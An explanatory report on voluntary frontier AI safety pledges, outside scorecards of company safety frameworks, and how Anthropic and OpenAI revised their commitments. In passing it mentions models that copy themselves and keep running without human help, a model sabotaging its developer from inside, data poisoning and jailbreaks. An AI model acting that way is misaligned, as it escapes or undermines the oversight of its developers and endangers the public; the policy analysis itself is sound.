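A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

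Most of these are conditions for joining. A company meets the review condition if its process could delay a release, even if it never has. The guidelines have to be public, but the criteria set no minimum for their content. The only commitments that clearly continue after a company joins are the participation and the three years of funding.

Neither the membership criteria nor the account of governance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* mentions suspending or expelling a member. The Forum's bylaws may include a rule for doing so.

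The board would presumably have to apply any such rule, and it consists of the members' employees. The Frontier Model Forum's last annual report listed six board members, one from each company, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. If a member weakened its guidelines, its own representative and those of five competitors would decide whether to object. The competitors might want to weaken their own guidelines later, and the Forum depends on its members' fees.

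### Sharing information

The Forum's members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The vulnerabilities include data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data, and the capabilities include a model's ability to act on its own, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

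Companies signed the agreement voluntarily, and they choose what to share under it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says the agreement "enables signatories to share information". If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on Anthropic's models, for example, it can now warn Anthropic through a confidential channel, with legal safeguards for trade secrets and against antitrust violations. But nothing in the Forum's descriptions of the agreement requires OpenAI to send the warning or sets a deadline for doing so.

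Competitors need this kind of permission because their lawyers would otherwise worry about how sharing technical information might look to an antitrust regulator. The Forum reports that members have used the channel to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of what they find members share. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers.

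The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) extended the same approach to governments. A developer might brief an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results, in an exchange that "may be informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement". This lets a company raise a concern before it is certain of it, but also lets it withhold embarrassing news.

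### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They agreed to have people inside and outside their companies red-team their models, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish each model's abilities and limits. The last two promises were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI to help solve major problems.

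The companies promised to look for danger but didn't say what they would do if they found it. A company could red-team a model, find that it helped with weapons, publish a cautious description of the problem and release the model anyway without breaking these promises. The promises also applied mainly to models more powerful than any available at the time, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

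In practice, companies reported on themselves. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI published an account of its work on its voluntary commitments, citing its network of outside red-teamers and its agreements with the American and British institutes, which had tested o1-preview and o1. These are real steps that outsiders could partly confirm, but a company that writes its own report can choose what to include.

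### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including developers from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France, Canada and China as well as the large American ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which restates most of the 2023 promises as "current best practices" and goes further in eight numbered paragraphs.

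Paragraphs II and IV are the most important. In paragraph II, a company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come to them. In paragraph IV, it promises to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

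The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could check on the day whether a company had published one. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies.

The rest of the text gives companies much more discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs, including in the ones on outside evaluations and government advice on thresholds. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking them, so a company can comply by explaining that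 no outsiders are involved.

The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model a year behind the leaders is not covered, even though it may still be dangerous.

### A company that moves its own threshold

A hypothetical company publishes a framework that says it won't release a model that at least doubles novices' success rate on a harmless task that stands in for making a biological weapon. In its uplift study, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% with it. When the company adds safeguards and repeats the study, 22% succeed with the model, still 2.2 times the rate without it. The company then raises its threshold from doubling to tripling, publishes its reasons, and releases the model the next day.

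The company has a reasonable defence. Paragraph II lets it set its own threshold and consult its government only "as appropriate". The opening of the commitments also says that signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided they announce the change and give their reasons, which the company has done.

Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", but the company defined its new threshold after it had seen the result. If that counts as pre-defined, the promise to hold back a model means almost nothing, because a company could always raise the threshold and release the model. The more natural reading is that the company has broken the pledge. But the clause about evolving approaches doesn't say whether a new threshold can apply to a model that has already failed the old one, and the signatories didn't appoint anyone to decide.

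The company would have kept the pledge if it had raised its threshold six months before the test and explained why, however unwise the new threshold was. If it had raised the threshold without telling anyone, it would clearly have broken its promise to be open about such changes.

A company might not even need to change the threshold. Under paragraph IV, the company itself assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough. An uplift study the size of Hong and colleagues' trial can't distinguish an increase of 2.2 times from one of 1.9 times. With a result that imprecise, the company could argue that its model was below the threshold, and a critic could use the same data to argue the opposite.

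### The Delhi commitments

Companies made no comparable promise at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), they agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data, by the next summit, and to evaluate how well their models work in a selection of languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they concern safety.

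Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, along with Indian developers including Sarvam and Soket AI. Each company can choose which systems to test and which tools and benchmarks to use. A company could keep the promise about languages by testing whether its model gives good farming advice in Telugu, without checking whether it refuses dangerous requests in Telugu. Requiring that check could have made the promise useful for safety, since the institutes' joint tests had found that safeguards usually worked somewhat worse outside English.

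Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how the summits' focus moved from the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to its adoption and role in development at New Delhi. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model still formally stood, but the new commitments made at New Delhi did not reinforce it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

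- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
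- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams and auditors

The companies also agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. The first deadlines fall in December 2026 and January 2027.

The outside auditor is the most significant addition, because a Seoul signatory did not need one. However, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company builds a filter meant to catch 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can approve it without asking whether missing one request in ten is acceptable.

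The quoted text doesn't mention capability thresholds, publishing the auditors' findings, or holding back a model. An auditor could therefore report serious problems privately to the board committee and still comply with the Accord, and the public might never know. The committee would have to ensure that the company fixed the problems, but the company wouldn't have to delay the release in the meantime.

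ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as saying after the meeting, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." The signatories left open turning the four steps into law later, and said they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

### The Paris call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. The call is separate from the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit.

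NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the signatories from a Canadian government statement. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

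BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary had attended the meeting. Britain also took part but isn't on Canada's list. Japan's position is less clear, since Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counted it among the endorsers but Canada's list omits it. The call remains open to new signatories.

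Ten companies sounds like broad support, but several of them don't build frontier models. Synthesia makes videos with AI presenters, for instance, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models. For the Forum's six members and xAI, the original signatories of the four safety pledges were:

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Paris call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
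| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to test them. They also agreed to set up ways of shutting their systems down and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and they plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

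The signatories also agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the institutes' network. They would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. This would be an improvement, because outsiders can rarely compare different companies' results today.

The companies have set no date for any of it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. The published accounts of the call also don't mention a promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. The companies agreed to be able to switch a system off, which helps after something has gone wrong, but not much if someone has already learned how to make a weapon.

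### Pressure without law

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may still face consequences. Journalists and competitors can publicize the broken promise, customers may leave, employees may resign, and governments may become less friendly. Each of these pressures has some effect, but they work better on some kinds of promises than on others.

Breaking a commitment damages a company's reputation only if outsiders can see the breach. A missed deadline for publishing a framework is visible to anyone, but almost nobody outside the company can tell if a model crossed a threshold in an internal test or if the company gave its testers too little time. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to publish the documents they promised than to follow them carefully.

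Customers care most about risks to themselves. The Accord's signatories said they wanted to build trust "with customers and the public", but the two groups want somewhat different things. A bank that buys an AI agent will ask whether an attacker can hijack it, because the bank would bear the loss. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. The severe risks in the Seoul commitments fall mostly on people who aren't customers, so companies face little market pressure to reduce them.

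Employees can know that a company has ignored its own framework long before outsiders do, and the company would struggle to replace its best researchers if they left in protest. But employees also have reasons to stay quiet, such as confidentiality agreements and shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. The whistleblower channels in the Paris call would help if governments set them up and employees trusted them.

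Governments can offer companies contracts and cooperation, or threaten to regulate them. The threat may be the most effective of these pressures, because companies that police themselves well can hope to avoid a stricter law. But it works only if they believe that failure will bring that law. Trump made this less believable when he praised the companies' self-policing on the day they signed the Accord.

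Competition, however, discourages companies from holding back a profitable model, since they may lose customers to a company that doesn't. In principle, a collective pledge solves this problem because every company holds back under the same conditions. The Seoul commitments solve it only partly, because each company sets its own threshold. A cautious company may still hold back a model while a less cautious competitor releases a similar one.

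### The case for voluntary pledges

Those who prefer voluntary pledges argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. The Seoul signatories reasonably gave "the evolving state of the science" as their reason for allowing approaches to change. A legislature that set a legal threshold for models' hacking ability in 2024 might have based it on the kind of public puzzles the American institute was then using, but within two years models were taking over whole simulated networks.

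Voluntary pledges are also quick to agree and can cross borders, whereas no single parliament could have written rules for all 16 Seoul signatories. Companies may also be more candid if what they disclose won't become evidence in a case against them. The Forum makes a related argument in its May 2026 brief, calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information.

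Critics reply that voluntary pledges have been tried for long enough. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a similar argument after the 2025 summit. He thought governments there should have turned the earlier pledges into requirements to test models before release and share the results, Olson reported in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

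The science of AI evaluation is young, which is a convincing reason to let companies revise their thresholds and test methods as they learn more. It is a much less convincing reason to let them judge whether they have kept their own promises. A pledge could let companies change their thresholds but require them to do so before testing a model, and an outsider could check the dates without a mature science of evaluation.

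## How do signatories score when outsiders check?

Anthropic and OpenAI usually come first and second when outsiders grade AI companies on their safety promises. But even they earned only about a third of the available marks when graders compared their safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Assessors have asked whether a company has published the document it promised, whether the document is any good, and whether the company follows it. The first question is easy to answer, and several groups have worked on the second. Outsiders can answer the third only in part, because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

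### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by December of that year, out of 20 signatories (the original 16 plus four that had joined since). The 12 are the Forum's six members plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

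METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM summarised how it already governs AI but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one only for AI that runs on its devices.

METR also found that all 12 frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only nine say when the company would halt a deployment. Only the eight frameworks from G42, xAI and the Forum's members do both. These two elements roughly match the two most important paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, so fewer than half of the 20 signatories had a framework containing both. Only seven frameworks say that the company will try to bring out a model's full ability when testing it.

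The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original 16 signatories just after the February deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades therefore reflect both whether a framework existed and how good it was, so an F alone doesn't show whether the framework was missing or weak.

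### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

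The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three criteria, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies met at most two criteria each, for a maximum of 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

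A zero shows only that outsiders couldn't confirm that a company had kept the promise, not that its weights are easy to steal. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three criteria with public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a fair criticism of the companies that said nothing.

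Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. The average score for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight that make them, it was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

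The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements. Random answers with the same share of yeses would have matched about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, for instance, depends on a single question.

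The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself helped, because the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks, but that question was worth only about 3 percentage points. A better explanation is that the Forum admits only companies that work on frontier models and already publish safety guidelines, and such companies would probably have scored well anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether joining the Forum or signing the pledge changed what companies did.

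### How weights change a ranking

The White House study gave all 30 questions the same weight. Other graders decide that some criteria matter more than others. Suppose a grader uses three criteria to score two invented companies:

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | Detailed and measurable: 90% | Partly defined: 50% |
| Outside audit | 1 | "May consider" one: 10% | Will have one every year: 75% |
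| Weight security | 1 | Some detail: 50% | Some detail: 50% |
| **Overall score** | | **60%** | **56%** |

To get Company A's score, the grader multiplies each percentage by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the total weight. This gives (2 × 90 + 10 + 50) ÷ 4 = 60%, the highest score.

The grader then decides that audits matter as much as thresholds and raises the weight of audits from 1 to 2. Company A's score falls to 50% and Company B's rises to 60%, although neither company has changed its policy. If a grader publishes the weights, readers can check whether a ranking depends on them.

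### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks this way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work at SaferAI, one of the civil society groups that later signed the Paris call. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

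A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% on one it covered partly and with little information, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. They published their reasoning for every score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. Almost none described a way to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

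The graders chose a very demanding standard, with criteria taken from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Someone with a different idea of good practice might have been more generous, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company could therefore improve its framework a great deal by copying its competitors, even if nuclear-style risk management is too much to ask.

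Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Anthropic was also slightly ahead on treating risks, but OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing them. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25% and the other three groups shared the rest equally.

G42's third place also needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. A company advised by SaferAI is likely to score well against SaferAI's idea of good practice, even if the researchers didn't mark it generously.

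Scores like these also go out of date quickly. The highest score in the study went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 by November.

Even when it was current, the score was weak evidence of whether the policy was strict enough. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for having thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model.

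### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies, including two that never signed the Seoul commitments (Alibaba and DeepSeek), but not Amazon or Microsoft.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which includes their plans for controlling much more capable AI. The summary says that no company did better than a C- in this area, but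 the highest grade in the institute's table is a D+.

These grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a mix of Bs and Ds. The institute and some of the experts also have strong views. The institute's Max Tegmark has called for mandatory testing, and one panel member, David Krueger, described the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans as "scandalous". A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have graded more leniently, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

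The grades also reflect more than a company's own policies. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has published one. The institute says this grade largely reflects Chinese regulation.

The institute repeats the exercise about every six months, which helps keep the scores current. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In that edition, only 0.07 grade points separated fourth place from sixth, so a small change could have reordered them. But xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, which is much harder to dismiss. OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C looks less serious, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had added two indicators, so the two editions aren't strictly comparable.

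### Reports on chemical and biological tests

A company can keep a promise to publish test results in a system card and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. It lists what a report should disclose, such as how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how uncertain the score is, and how human experts did on the same test. The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to a single test because some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones.

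Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three system cards published between April and June 2025, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They judged whether each report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and asked the companies' safety teams for comments before finalising the results.

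OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so these companies too could improve by copying one another. No report met the other seven. For instance, none included a sample question, fully described the elicitation, or said what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

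Missing details can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. In that version, OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer. Under a harder method that the test's creators published later, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

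Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

STREAM handles secrecy better than the White House study did. A company that leaves out a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an outsider has seen the information and vouches for it.

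The results are old and cover only three reports, which the researchers chose partly because they were unusually detailed. Most other companies' reports at the time were probably worse. The study also doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because the companies had never agreed to follow STREAM, which didn't exist when they published these reports.

### Where the assessments agree

The three broadest assessments produced these results for the Forum's members and four other companies:

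| Company | White House promises, 2024 | Quality of framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
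| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable. OpenAI scored 83% because it had published some evidence for most of the White House promises, and 33% because its framework fell far short of what the graders would expect in a nuclear plant.

The order of the companies is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in every column. Nvidia and Cohere rank below the Forum's members in both columns that include them. Mistral and xAI do badly wherever graders include them, though xAI's framework scored only slightly below Amazon's and Microsoft's.

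Graders disagree more about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google's relies more on wording that lets it decide later. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also counted factors such as safety research and model cards, which SaferAI's researchers had deliberately left out.

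The agreement among these graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that writes a lot about safety will tend to score well with all of them, even if it is no more careful than one that writes little.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

None of these assessments systematically checks whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring conduct, but they studied the White House promises and relied on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute's experts considered some conduct, including military work and how models score on safety benchmarks, but combined it with everything else in a single grade. Reed and colleagues examined what companies reported but did not compare it with what the companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies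 would follow their frameworks, though they warned that this might not happen and mentioned that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its test results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply with their frameworks. It attributes this partly to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public, and the lack of standard external audits.

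Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold until its safeguards work. To check whether it complied, an outsider would need to know when the company set the threshold, what its internal tests found, how well the safeguards worked, and who approved the release. A published framework shows at most when the threshold was set, and a system card gives only the company's account of some of the rest.

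## Which companies have scaled back their written commitments, and why?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each weakened important promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic made the biggest cut in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Both companies also added stricter rules. Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, while xAI finished its own late.

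The main cuts by Anthropic and OpenAI are of four kinds:

| Date | Company | Old rule | New rule | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more tests | Threshold moved |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Terms of service and monitoring cover persuasion | Risk removed |
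| April 2025 | OpenAI | Required safeguards don't depend on rivals | OpenAI may lower them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Duty made conditional on rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard covers most insiders | Standard excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state | Risk removed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Duty made conditional on rivals |
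| February 2026 | Anthropic | Keep the risk from its own models acceptable | Publish the risk and explain why the benefits justify it | Promise replaced by disclosure |

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

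The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Most early models needed only ASL-2. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3, which has stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic included an exception to this promise in a footnote to the October 2024 version of the policy. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its own models would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Few people seem to have noticed the footnote, and Anthropic later described the old policy as if the footnote hadn't existed.

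### The first revisions

Anthropic relaxed several rules in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. It also reports that the tests in one subject weren't designed to leave the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to give warning well before a model acquired a dangerous ability.

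The company then extended the interval between full tests from three months of improvements to six, and replaced the fixed margin with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results. It said that the three-month interval had led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial, but loosening a rule soon after missing it gives outsiders little reason to expect the company to keep the next one.

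Anthropic also moved a threshold for stronger safeguards. Its 2023 policy required them for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. From October 2024, this ability only triggered more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that, at the level it had first chosen, the ability wasn't dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make the case that a model was still well short of each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company, although outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

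In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build CBRN weapons. In the same revision it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reasoning is scientifically sensible, but the change lets the company build a model before deciding what would make the next one too dangerous.

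### The security change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

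Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. The other danger at this level was that a model could sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

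The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but could never undo a leak. If one employee posted the weights online, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely, but it called the change a minor revision even though the standard no longer covers some of the people best placed to steal a model.

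### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and be more open about its decisions. The main change separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure, with a table that lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all frontier developers in another. The policy recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For the most capable models, this would probably require security close to RAND SL4, a level meant to withstand most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

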